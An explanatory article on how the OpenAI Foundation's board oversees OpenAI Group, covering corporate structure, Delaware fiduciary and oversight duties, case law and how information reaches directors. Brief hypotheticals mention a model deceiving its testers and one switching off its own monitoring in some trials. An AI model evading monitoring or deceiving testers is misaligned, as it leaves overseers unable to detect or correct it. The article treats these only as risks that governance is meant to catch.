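# How nonprofit boards oversee for-profit AI developers: duties, information and limits

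## What does it mean for a nonprofit to control an AI company?

Some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence answer to a board that is legally bound to serve a public mission, not investors. The main case is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses every director of the company that runs OpenAI's business, although it owns less than a quarter of that company. The charity's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. The charity's directors must make sure that a very large and fast-growing business serves that mission.

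### Boards, nonprofits and subsidiaries

A corporation is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. An ordinary business corporation has shareholders, who invest money in return for a claim on the profits and, usually, a vote for directors. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may earn more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for the purpose stated in its founding documents, and its directors and managers may not share it among themselves. A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognises as a public good, and in return the tax authorities exempt most of its income from tax.

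Both kinds of corporation have a board of directors, the highest authority inside the organisation. Directors decide by vote, and a single director can do very little alone. Most have other jobs. They meet several times a year and leave daily management to the chief executive and staff. The board hires and can dismiss the chief executive. It also approves decisions too large to leave to management, such as a merger or a major financing. Between those decisions, directors monitor the company by reading reports, questioning managers and commissioning audits. The rest of the job depends on this monitoring, because directors who do not know how the company is doing cannot tell whether its chief executive should stay or a proposed deal is wise.

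A subsidiary is a company that another company, the parent, controls. Charities set up for-profit subsidiaries for many reasons, but the relevant one here is to raise money. A charity cannot sell shares, so it can raise funds only from gifts, grants, loans and its own earnings. A for-profit subsidiary can sell shares, and investors may well invest a billion dollars in it even if they would never donate that much.

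OpenAI's current subsidiary is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, notes that directors decide for themselves how to weigh those interests and what to report about the good and harm the company does (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). A public benefit corporation does not need a nonprofit parent. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic is a public benefit corporation without one.

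### Control without majority ownership

A nonprofit can control a business by owning the entity that manages it. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners contribute money, share in the profits and have almost no say in management. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) can similarly sign an agreement that names a manager to run it, no matter who owns the larger part of the company. A nonprofit that owns the general partner or the manager therefore controls the business, even if outsiders supplied nearly all the money and will collect nearly all the profit.

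A nonprofit can also hold shares that elect the directors. An ordinary share combines a claim on the company's value with a vote, but company law allows companies to separate the two. For example, investors might hold 90 of a company's 100 ordinary shares, while a charity holds the other ten and one special share with the sole right to appoint and remove directors. The investors would receive 90% of any dividend, but the charity would choose the whole board. Founders of technology companies often keep control through a milder version, with shares that carry ten votes each.

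The nonprofit does not need to own most of the business in either arrangement, though it may. The Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit, both owns and controls *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a public benefit corporation. But a charity that owns half or less of a business can still control the decisions that matter to its purpose. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes a 2004 ruling by the US tax authorities on a university and a video-training firm. Each partner owned half of a joint company that trained teachers and chose three of its six directors. However, the university alone approved the curriculum, materials and instructors, and set the standard for completing a course. The tax authorities concluded that the venture served the university's educational purpose and did not endanger its tax exemption.

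### OpenAI as a nonprofit, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, wanted a research laboratory free of commercial pressure, and its 2016 tax return described the work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The board had full control, and because the nonprofit had no shares, nobody held an economic interest in it.

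Donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI at the start, but its tax filings record only about $133 million received by 2021. The board concluded that gifts and grants would not be enough to achieve the charity's purpose.

### The capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary and kept control of it as sole owner of its manager, a small company called OpenAI GP LLC. That company was the general partner of a new limited partnership, OpenAI LP, and managed an operating company beneath the partnership. Employees and outside investors bought into the partnership. Microsoft took a minority stake in the operating company, 49% according to Aprill and colleagues in January 2024. Ebrahim writes that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, and received no seat on the nonprofit's board.

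OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, later investors were to accept lower caps, and any money above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Few companies ever return a hundredfold, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI built AGI and the technology produced unprecedented wealth. The founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the 2019 announcement that, if OpenAI succeeded, they expected it to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. In that case, nearly all of the proceeds would have gone to the nonprofit.

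Every investor and employee signed an agreement that put the general partner's duty to OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make money. Under its terms, the partnership might never make a profit, and the general partner could spend all of the partnership's cash on research without owing the limited partners anything. The operating company's agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

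These terms allowed the board to forgo profit but could not ensure that it would. Aprill and colleagues argue that even the most carefully designed structure is worthless unless directors carry out their fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for the charity's purpose rather than for themselves.

The nonprofit probably never held most of the economic interest in this period. It did not publish its share, but Aprill and colleagues inferred from its tax return that the share was 50% or less. The return did not classify the operating company as a "controlled entity", a tax category that requires owning more than half. The nonprofit therefore did not control the company for tax purposes, although it managed the company outright.

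### The Foundation and the Group, since October 2025

The capped structure became harder to finance as the sums grew. Ebrahim reports that investors supplied $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that their money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with ordinary shares and no profit cap. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) adds that another $22.5 billion from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank depended on a restructuring.

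In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, saying it had held discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit used to control the business by owning its manager. It now does so through special Class N shares, which, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, let it appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time.

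The change also placed a second board between the Foundation's board and the executives. The Foundation's board now chooses this second board, which supervises the executives. In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were dual directors, meaning they sat on both boards.

Economic interests changed more than control. The profit cap was removed, and all holders now own ordinary stock, so their holdings rise and fall in value together. At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. Microsoft (2025) put its share at 32.5%, excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

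The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps, which might have been worth nothing or almost everything, in exchange for an immediate, fixed fraction of the company. Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, presented this as a gain, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

Critics thought the nonprofit received too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. OpenAI responded that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional stock, and the amount grows with the price. The warrant restores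 part of the nonprofit's old claim on the gains from extraordinary success, but the size of that part depends on the share price in 2040, so the dispute over fairness cannot yet be settled.

The percentages have fallen since the closing because each sale of new shares divides the company among more owners. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) closed a funding round of $122 billion in committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. On those figures, the new investors would hold about 14%, and a holder who bought nothing would go from 26% to about 22%. Microsoft held 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not explain the decline, but its share would be expected to fall gradually if investors pay their commitments in instalments. The Foundation now holds roughly 22%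 to 23%.

The OpenAI Foundation's assets have grown even though its percentage stake in the company has shrunk. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

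It also gave the directors a second job, overseeing the $25 billion that the Foundation has committed to health research and protection against AI's risks. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is stock in the company it supervises. A decision that slows the business for the sake of the mission would therefore shrink the charity's endowment, at least on paper.

Diluting the Foundation's stake does not affect its right to appoint directors. Ebrahim writes that by holding only 26%, the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses its claim on profits with its power to choose the board. The same article lists the Foundation's right to appoint every Group director among the new structure's safeguards. The worry has some force in a looser sense, because OpenAI depends on investors for its next tens of billions of dollars, and they can decline to invest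 even if they cannot vote.

Ebrahim also draws attention to the wording of OpenAI's mission. The 2023 tax return included the phrase "safely benefits humanity", but the 2024 return omitted "safely". The word was also absent from the mission statements that Aprill and colleagues quote from the 2016 and 2021 returns, so its omission is less telling than it looks. Those earlier statements did include the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return, which was also gone by 2024. The loss of that phrase probably matters more to a board that has to judge whether a business is serving its mission.

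### The difficulty of supervising

On paper, the Foundation's directors can replace the entire leadership of one of the world's most valuable private companies. To use that power well, they have to know when the company is departing from its mission, which is hard for them to find out. They work part-time, the business changes from month to month, and many safety decisions are technical, such as whether a test of a new model was adequate or whether a known fault is serious enough to delay a release. Directors learn most of what they know about these matters from the managers they are supposed to judge. Managers can mislead a board without lying, by leaving something out or reporting it late, and a director who has never heard of a problem has no reason to ask about it. OpenAI's board had this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and took him back five days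 later. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, wrote afterwards that the decision concerned the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company".

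## To whom do the directors owe their duties, and what must they do?

The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs both of their boards. Delaware has no separate statute for nonprofits, as Aprill and colleagues point out, so charities incorporate under the same statute as businesses. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the rules for company boards also apply to a nonprofit's board, unless the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) provides otherwise. Charity directors and company directors therefore owe the same basic duties, but they serve different interests.

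### Care, loyalty and obedience

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors must obtain the information that matters to the decision and read it critically, though they need not read everything. A court reviewing their conduct looks at how long they had, what they read, how closely they questioned it and whether they took expert advice. It will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent, meaning they fell drastically short of what a careful director would do. Even then, the corporation's certificate of incorporation may exempt them from paying damages.

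Under the duty of loyalty, directors must act in good faith for the corporation's benefit and may not use their position to benefit themselves. They also may not cause the corporation to break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. A certificate of incorporation cannot excuse directors from paying damages for disloyalty, so people who sue directors for money usually try to prove disloyalty.

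Some judges and scholars add a duty of obedience to a charity's purpose. A New York court relied on this duty in 1999 when it refused to let the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital sell its buildings and spend the proceeds on clinics, a plan that would have ended the work the hospital existed to do. Others consider the duty redundant, because loyalty to a charity already means loyalty to its purpose. Aprill and colleagues seem to take this view of OpenAI, since they name only loyalty and care, and write that the directors owe both to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes.

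Delaware's courts have reached a similar position without the separate label. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, a 1963 case that Aprill and colleagues cite, the court held that a charitable corporation must use its property solely for its corporate purposes. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court judged a foundation's directors by the standards for company directors, which are looser than those for trustees. But it added that the directors had a special duty to advance the foundation's charitable goals.

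Whether obedience is a separate duty matters most when directors sincerely misread the nonprofit's purpose. If it is separate, a judge could ask whether a decision fitted that purpose, whatever the directors believed, while under the duty of loyalty alone the judge asks mainly whether they acted in good faith. The difference may be small in practice for OpenAI, because its purpose is so broad that a director could defend either a fast release or a long delay as the better way to make AGI benefit humanity.

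### Why courts defer to boards

Delaware's courts presume that a board decided properly. Under this presumption, called the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board acted carefully and in good faith. Directors are not liable just because such a decision turns out very badly.

This deference covers even decisions that a judge considers "stupid" or "irrational", according to *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Allen, who headed Delaware's trial court for company disputes, the Court of Chancery, wrote that directors are not liable for such decisions as long as they followed a rational process or tried in good faith to advance the corporation's interests. Investors can spread their money over many companies, so they benefit when each company takes risks. Directors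 would take too few risks if they had to pay for honest mistakes.

That reasoning fits a charity like the OpenAI Foundation less well, because the public cannot offset a catastrophe the way an investor can offset one company's failure with another's success. Delaware's courts still judge charity directors by corporate standards, so the Foundation's directors have much the same protection as the directors of a software company.

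Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the corporation's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the corporation chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their competence. Part-time directors can hardly avoid relying on such reports, since they cannot repeat a laboratory's safety tests themselves.

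Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on bad information, but it does nothing to improve that information, and it can leave a better-informed director more exposed to liability. If a chief executive tells the board that a model has passed its safety review, and nobody has reason to doubt it, the directors are protected even if the statement is false. A director who has read a memo from the testing team that contradicts the chief executive is less protected, because she cannot easily claim to have relied on the statement in good faith.

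### One vote, three kinds of director

Suppose that in tests, a company's new model occasionally gave useful help with making a dangerous pathogen, and the engineers do not yet know why. The company could release the model now or spend three months investigating. The delay would cost $600 million in profit. The staff's rough guess is that an immediate release carries a 1% chance of a serious accident, which would cost the company $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers and do $200 billion of harm to the public. Neither choice would break the law.

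A director of an ordinary corporation must seek the greatest long-term value for its stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that such a director may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. The expected cost of an accident to the company is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and waiting would cost $600 million, so the director should vote to release. The $2 billion of expected harm to the public counts only to the extent that it harms the company, for example through regulation or a damaged reputation. In practice, the director could still vote to wait, because a court would accept almost any sincere argument that waiting benefits stockholders in the long run, but she could not openly sacrifice the stockholders' money for the public's sake.

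A director of a public benefit corporation must count the harm to the public directly. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. Section 362 defines that benefit broadly, to include scientific, medical and educational effects. In the example, the balance seems to favour waiting, since the total expected harm of $2.1 billion exceeds $600 million. But the statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and a director could reasonably distrust the staff's guess or believe that the model's benefits to its users justify the risk.

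A court would probably uphold either vote. Under section 365(b), a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court read the last requirement as excluding only corporate waste, roughly a decision so one-sided that no sensible person could defend it.

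That reading comes from *Drakes Landing*, a ruling of July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was running short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted financing that could raise two existing investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not tested the market properly. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that this rule cannot apply to directors who must balance other interests against price. It dismissed the claims under section 365(b), but left open whether it might examine such a sale more closely than an everyday decision.

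A charity's director gives no independent weight to investors' profit. The $600 million matters only if it would help the charity achieve its purpose, say by paying for safety research. The director's duty to the charity therefore restricts her reasons for a vote more than the result. She would be disloyal if she voted for release to enrich investors, but not if she honestly believed the model would do the public more good than harm, and in that case the business judgment rule would protect her too.

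The three duties can lead to the same vote, but they differ in how far they let directors lose money. An ordinary director needs a business reason to wait, a director of a public benefit corporation may trade profit for safety, and a charity director must put the charity's purpose first. OpenAI Group is a special case among public benefit corporations because, since October 2025, its directors have had to consider only the mission, not investors' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

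### The oversight duty

The example assumes that the safety finding reached the board. The case is often harder when the finding stayed with the staff, so the directors never voted on it. The business judgment rule offers little help then, because the board made no judgment. For such cases, Delaware's courts have developed an oversight duty, which requires directors to set up a system that reports serious risks to them and to respond to its warnings.

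The duty of oversight used to be much weaker. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to install "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion.

The *Caremark* decision changed this in 1996. Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees in 90 branches, paid doctors under consulting and research contracts, and prosecutors alleged that some of the payments were illegal rewards for referring patients. In August 1994, the day after the first indictment, stockholders brought a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements.

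Allen had to decide only whether to approve a settlement. He approved it, finding the claims extremely weak because the board had an ethics committee, internal audits and outside reviews. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for informing them about both legal compliance and business performance. Directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to create a reporting system.

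Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). Employees of a bank owned by AmSouth had not reported suspicious transactions, including payments connected to a fraud on more than forty investors. The bank and AmSouth paid $50 million. Stockholders sued AmSouth's directors and lost because the company had a compliance system, even though it had failed. The system included a department of nineteen people and an officer who briefed the board every year.

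Under *Stone*, directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew that they were not doing their job. The court classed such a breach as disloyalty, even if the directors gained nothing personally, so a certificate of incorporation cannot excuse them from damages.

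For years the standard seemed almost impossible to meet. Then, in 2015, Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria killed three people. According to the stockholders' complaint, the company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Managers knew about them, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of listeria until after the first recall. The directors did hear good news about sanitation, including that an outside audit had gone well.

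The lower court dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections and that the stockholders were only complaining that these had not worked. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision (Strine, 2019). The manuals and inspections showed that managers had followed certain rules, but not that the board had any way of learning about food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. *Marchand* requires directors to make a real effort to monitor whatever risk is central to the business. The directors of an AI developer could fall short even if the company had a large safety team and outside testers, if none of those groups' findings regularly reached the board.

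Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. None of the board's five committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but allegedly never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety between the aircraft's development and its grounding. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the other alleged breach was that the directors ignored safety warnings between the first crash and the second. A general risk committee may therefore not be enough, even at a large company with a specialist regulator.

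Stockholders of McDonald's sued its head of human resources, David Fairhurst, for allegedly ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that a board can receive timely information only if the officers who run the company help to supply it. Millard, Frank and colleagues explain in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims* that he therefore held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, and let the claim against Fairhurst proceed. By this reasoning, the head of safety at an AI company may not knowingly withhold a serious warning from the board.

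The McDonald's directors did better in court than Fairhurst. The law firm Goodwin (2023) reports that Laster dismissed the claims against them on 1 March. The directors had learned of the harassment and acted against it, and the oversight duty does not require such action to succeed.

### Why oversight claims usually fail

Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and most later cases have proved him right. Stockholders have to allege specific facts at the outset, usually from board minutes and other records they have persuaded the company to hand over. They must also show bad faith, which a board can usually rebut with evidence that it had some sort of system. Strine lists a case against General Motors in which people had died, but the court dismissed the claim because the stockholders were really arguing that the reporting system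 should have been better. In another, the directors escaped liability even though managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee.

Boeing and Blue Bell are exceptions because their boards allegedly had no system for overseeing the most important risk. Both rulings decided only that the claims could go forward, not that the directors were liable. A board can thus avoid most of the legal danger by creating a safety committee, scheduling regular reports and recording that it discussed them. Courts largely leave the board to judge whether the reports are any good.

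Courts have said much less about how the duty applies to nonprofits. The reasoning in *Caremark* should carry over, because the statutory rules on boards cover nonprofits and a charity's directors need information as much as a company's do. But the Delaware cases described here all concern businesses with stockholders. In Pennsylvania, a jury awarded $2.25 million against directors and officers of the Lemington Home, a nonprofit nursing home in Pittsburgh whose board had kept an administrator in her post despite repeated signs of mismanagement. A federal appeals court upheld that award in 2015 under Pennsylvania's duty of care. The case shows that nonprofit directors can be held liable for poor oversight, but it doesn't settle what Delaware would require.

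It is also unclear whether the duty covers dangers that involve no lawbreaking. Allen wrote that the reporting system should cover business performance, and Strine likewise included a company's "operational viability". But Allen tied liability to losses from breaking the law, and the successful claims at Blue Bell, Boeing and McDonald's all involved dangers that the law already regulated. Judges do not want to hold directors liable for every business risk that goes wrong, and the court dismissed the oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the company lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, which were risky but lawful investments.

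A model's unexplained ability to deceive its testers might fall on either side of this line. If a statute required the developer to test for that ability and report it, a board that ignored the subject would look much like Blue Bell's. Without such a statute, the developer's lawyers would compare the danger to Citigroup's mortgages. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a weaker excuse than most for ignoring the danger, because a lawful product that endangers humanity would still defeat their charity's purpose. This is a good argument for a wider oversight duty there, but Delaware's courts have not yet ruled on it.

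### Duties between parent and subsidiary

A parent's directors are responsible for overseeing a subsidiary's risks. In *Stone*, the violations happened at a bank that AmSouth wholly owned, and the court examined what AmSouth's own board had done to monitor compliance there. Blue Bell's structure was closer to OpenAI's old one. The company that the stockholders sued owned 69.6% of the partnership that made the ice cream, and all of that partnership's general partner. The lower court asked the parties how this affected the directors' duties, and then treated the group as a single enterprise, an approach Strine called sensible and proper.

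Unlike Blue Bell's parent, the OpenAI Foundation makes its own grants and appoints a separate board to run OpenAI Group. It also owns a much smaller share of the business. A court might therefore expect its directors to know less about daily operations. But nearly all of the Foundation's wealth and much of its influence over AGI depend on OpenAI Group, so its directors would struggle to argue that the company's safety was not their responsibility.

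The duties of a subsidiary's directors depend on whether the parent is its only owner. The leading case is *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern*, from 1988. Panhandle, a pipeline company, was about to distribute the shares of its wholly owned subsidiary Anadarko to its own stockholders. Shortly before it did, Anadarko's board agreed to contract changes that favoured Panhandle. Anadarko later objected, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's stockholders, and that they owed no separate duty of loyalty to Anadarko's future stockholders before the shares were distributed.

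Because OpenAI Group has outside investors, its directors owe duties to the corporation and all of its stockholders, and cannot run it solely for the OpenAI Foundation, which appointed them. Holders other than the Foundation own more than three-quarters of the company. If the Foundation owned all of it, the directors could forgo any amount of profit for the mission, because their only stockholder would be a charity that wanted them to. Most of the directors are dual directors, who owe one duty to the charity and another to the company, sometimes on the same question.

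The capped-profit company also had outside investors, but it dealt with the problem by contract. Delaware law lets partnerships and LLCs rewrite their managers' fiduciary duties almost freely. OpenAI's investors had agreed in writing that the mission came before profit, so they had little basis to object when a manager put the mission first.

### Did the 2025 restructuring weaken the duty to the mission?

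Critics of the restructuring thought OpenAI was giving up this advantage. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group that includes a former OpenAI employee and the law professor Michael Dorff, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in May 2025, just after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The group argued that control would not be enough, because directors of a public benefit corporation only have to weigh the mission against profit.

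The power to appoint directors only partly solves this problem. A director chosen by the nonprofit has the same balancing duty as one chosen by investors, so she might conclude in good faith that profit should prevail in a particular case. The nonprofit could dismiss her, but her replacement would face the same facts under the same duty. Not For Private Gain also called the public benefit obligation "toothless in practice", because only large stockholders can enforce it and no reported case showed that any had done so. The group asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI write the mission's priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

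OpenAI's public answer at the time, which the group quotes, was that the new company "will have the same mission" and that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control it. This did not really meet the objection, because directors of two companies with the same mission can be free to give it very different weight. The terms OpenAI adopted in October 2025 were a better answer, since they let the Foundation replace the Group's directors at any time and put the mission first in safety and security decisions. They did not restore the mission's old priority in other decisions, such as how fast to grow, what to charge or which customers to serve.

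The critics are right that the duty is weaker on those questions. *Drakes Landing* reduces the loss a little, because the low bar in section 365(b) also protects directors who give up profit for the mission. An investor who sued OpenAI Group's board for turning down a lucrative but harmful contract would probably lose, provided that the directors were informed and had no conflicting interest. So would an investor who sued because the board had accepted the contract. The old agreement required the company's managers to put the mission first in such a case, while the present rules mostly leave the choice to the directors.

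## How does information reach a board, and why does it fail to?

To use their discretion, OpenAI's directors depend on information from board papers, committees, internal auditors, staff, whistleblower lines, their own advisers and outside assessors. Executives can filter what reaches the board through almost all of these channels, usually without breaking a rule.

### The channels and who controls them

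Directors get most of their information from papers that executives write for each meeting, which can run to hundreds of pages. The chief executive and the chair usually settle the agenda. An executive who wants the board to overlook a subject can leave it out of the papers, bury it in an appendix or send it the night before the meeting. Executives can also steer a decision by offering the board one sensible option and two that nobody would choose.

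A committee of three or four directors can examine a subject such as accounts or safety more closely than the full board can. Its members question the responsible managers for a few hours and report to the other directors. The committee's chair decides what to pass on, so the full board may hear only a ten-minute summary of a three-hour discussion. The committee still gets most of its material from managers.

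Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's procedures work in practice. In a well-run company they report to a board committee, so the executives they inspect cannot edit their findings. A chief executive can still weaken them by trimming their budget or keeping a sensitive subject out of the year's audit plan.

Directors can also talk to staff directly. Many companies ask them to arrange these conversations through the chief executive or the general counsel, the company's top lawyer. This avoids confusion about who gives the orders, but it also lets executives know who has been talking to the board. An engineer may be less candid as a result, because she will still work for her manager after the director leaves.

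A whistleblower line lets employees report wrongdoing, often anonymously. The legal or personnel department commonly sorts the reports, and its staff work for the chief executive. If they classify a safety complaint as a quarrel between colleagues, the directors may see it only as one of the complaints counted in a quarterly table.

The board formally controls its own lawyers and technical experts, but management often suggests which firm to hire and supplies the documents it works from. The firm may also fail to reach the people who know most. *The Washington Post* reported that the investigation into Altman's 2023 dismissal gave employees no way to share information confidentially, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

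Outside assessors need the company's permission for access, so the company can choose them and limit what they see. It may also control what they publish. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of the results.

### A director's right to see the records

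Directors can also seek information themselves, without waiting for any of these people to report it. Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a director inspect the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that her purpose is improper.

A director's right to information extends to most legal advice. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Morgans Hotel Group had withheld its lawyers' advice from Jason Kalisman, a director who disagreed with his fellow directors over a recapitalisation. Vice Chancellor Laster called the right "essentially unfettered in nature" and held that a company generally cannot claim privilege against a director over advice that its lawyers gave the board while he was serving on it.

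Laster allowed three exceptions. A company can withhold information from a director if he agreed in advance to go without it, if the board openly formed a committee with its own lawyers and left him off it, or if he is in such clear conflict with the company that he can no longer reasonably regard its lawyers as his own.

None of these exceptions lets a chief executive decide alone what directors see. In 2020, the Court of Chancery ruled on this in litigation over WeWork, the office-rental company, whose managers had withheld legal communications from a committee of directors. Chancellor Andre Bouchard held that managers could not restrict directors' access without the board's authority.

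A director has a strong right to demand documents, but she cannot demand a memo she has never heard of, and if she asks for everything about safety, she will get more than she can read. Suing her own company would also damage the working relationship that the other channels of information depend on.

OpenAI has two boards, and Section 220(d) gives a director access only to the records of the corporation on whose board she sits. A director on both boards can therefore ask for OpenAI Group's test results, but one who sits only on the nonprofit's board can demand only the Foundation's records. To see the Group's, she would probably have to rely on the Foundation's power over its subsidiary, an agreement between the two, or a director who sits on both boards. She has some support in *Kalisman*, where Laster wrote that a stockholder can generally see what its representative on the board sees.

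### Why a chief executive might tell a tough board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, models when a chief executive volunteers information to a board that both advises and monitors her. In the model, she gains from sharing information because the board needs it to give good advice. But the same information helps directors intervene, and she may lose a project she wants. The more she expects them to intervene, the less she discloses. Stockholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management, because a tougher one may know too little to advise or monitor well.

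In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a chief executive knows of a fault in a product she wants to launch. The board's advice would be worth 10 points to her, and she would lose 40 if the launch were stopped. If she keeps quiet, the board still has a 10% chance of discovering the fault. Once it knows about the fault, a friendly board stops the launch 20% of the time and a tough board 60%.

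| | Friendly board | Tough board |
|---|---|---|
| Her average result if she tells | 10 − (20% × 40) = +2 | 10 − (60% × 40) = −14 |
| Her average result if she keeps quiet | −(10% × 20% × 40) = −0.8 | −(10% × 60% × 40) = −2.4 |
| What she does | Tells | Keeps quiet |
| Faulty launches the board stops | 20% | 6% |

The tough board stops fewer faulty launches because it rarely hears of a fault. It would have to discover about 58% of faults by itself before the chief executive did better by reporting them. If the board dismissed any chief executive it caught hiding a fault, and she lost another 60 points as a result, a 17% chance of discovery would be enough. This would work only if she believed the threat, which she might doubt because OpenAI's board took Altman back five days after dismissing him.

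The case for a friendly board also assumes that the chief executive wants its advice. Part-time directors may have little to teach an AI laboratory about testing its models. If their advice were worth 1 point instead of 10, she would be open with the board only if it stopped fewer than 3% of the faulty launches it knew about, and it would then protect almost nobody. For an AI developer, giving the board better ways to find things out looks more promising than making it friendlier.

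Adams and Ferreira also considered systems with two boards, as in Germany, where one board runs the company and another supervises it. A chief executive can be open with advisers if they do not also monitor her. OpenAI's two boards share most of their members, so Altman cannot confide in one board without informing the other.

### How a warning gets weaker on the way up

Information can also disappear when nobody wants to hide it. Suppose a tester writes: "In 12 of 400 trials the model switched off its own monitoring. We don't know why, and we need six weeks to find out." Her team leader has eight findings to summarise, so he writes that the model interfered with monitoring in 3% of trials and that the team is investigating. The head of safety includes this in a list of fifteen known issues. The head of research tells the chief executive that work on the known issues is under way. The board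 paper reads, "Testing is complete and the team is addressing the remaining issues."

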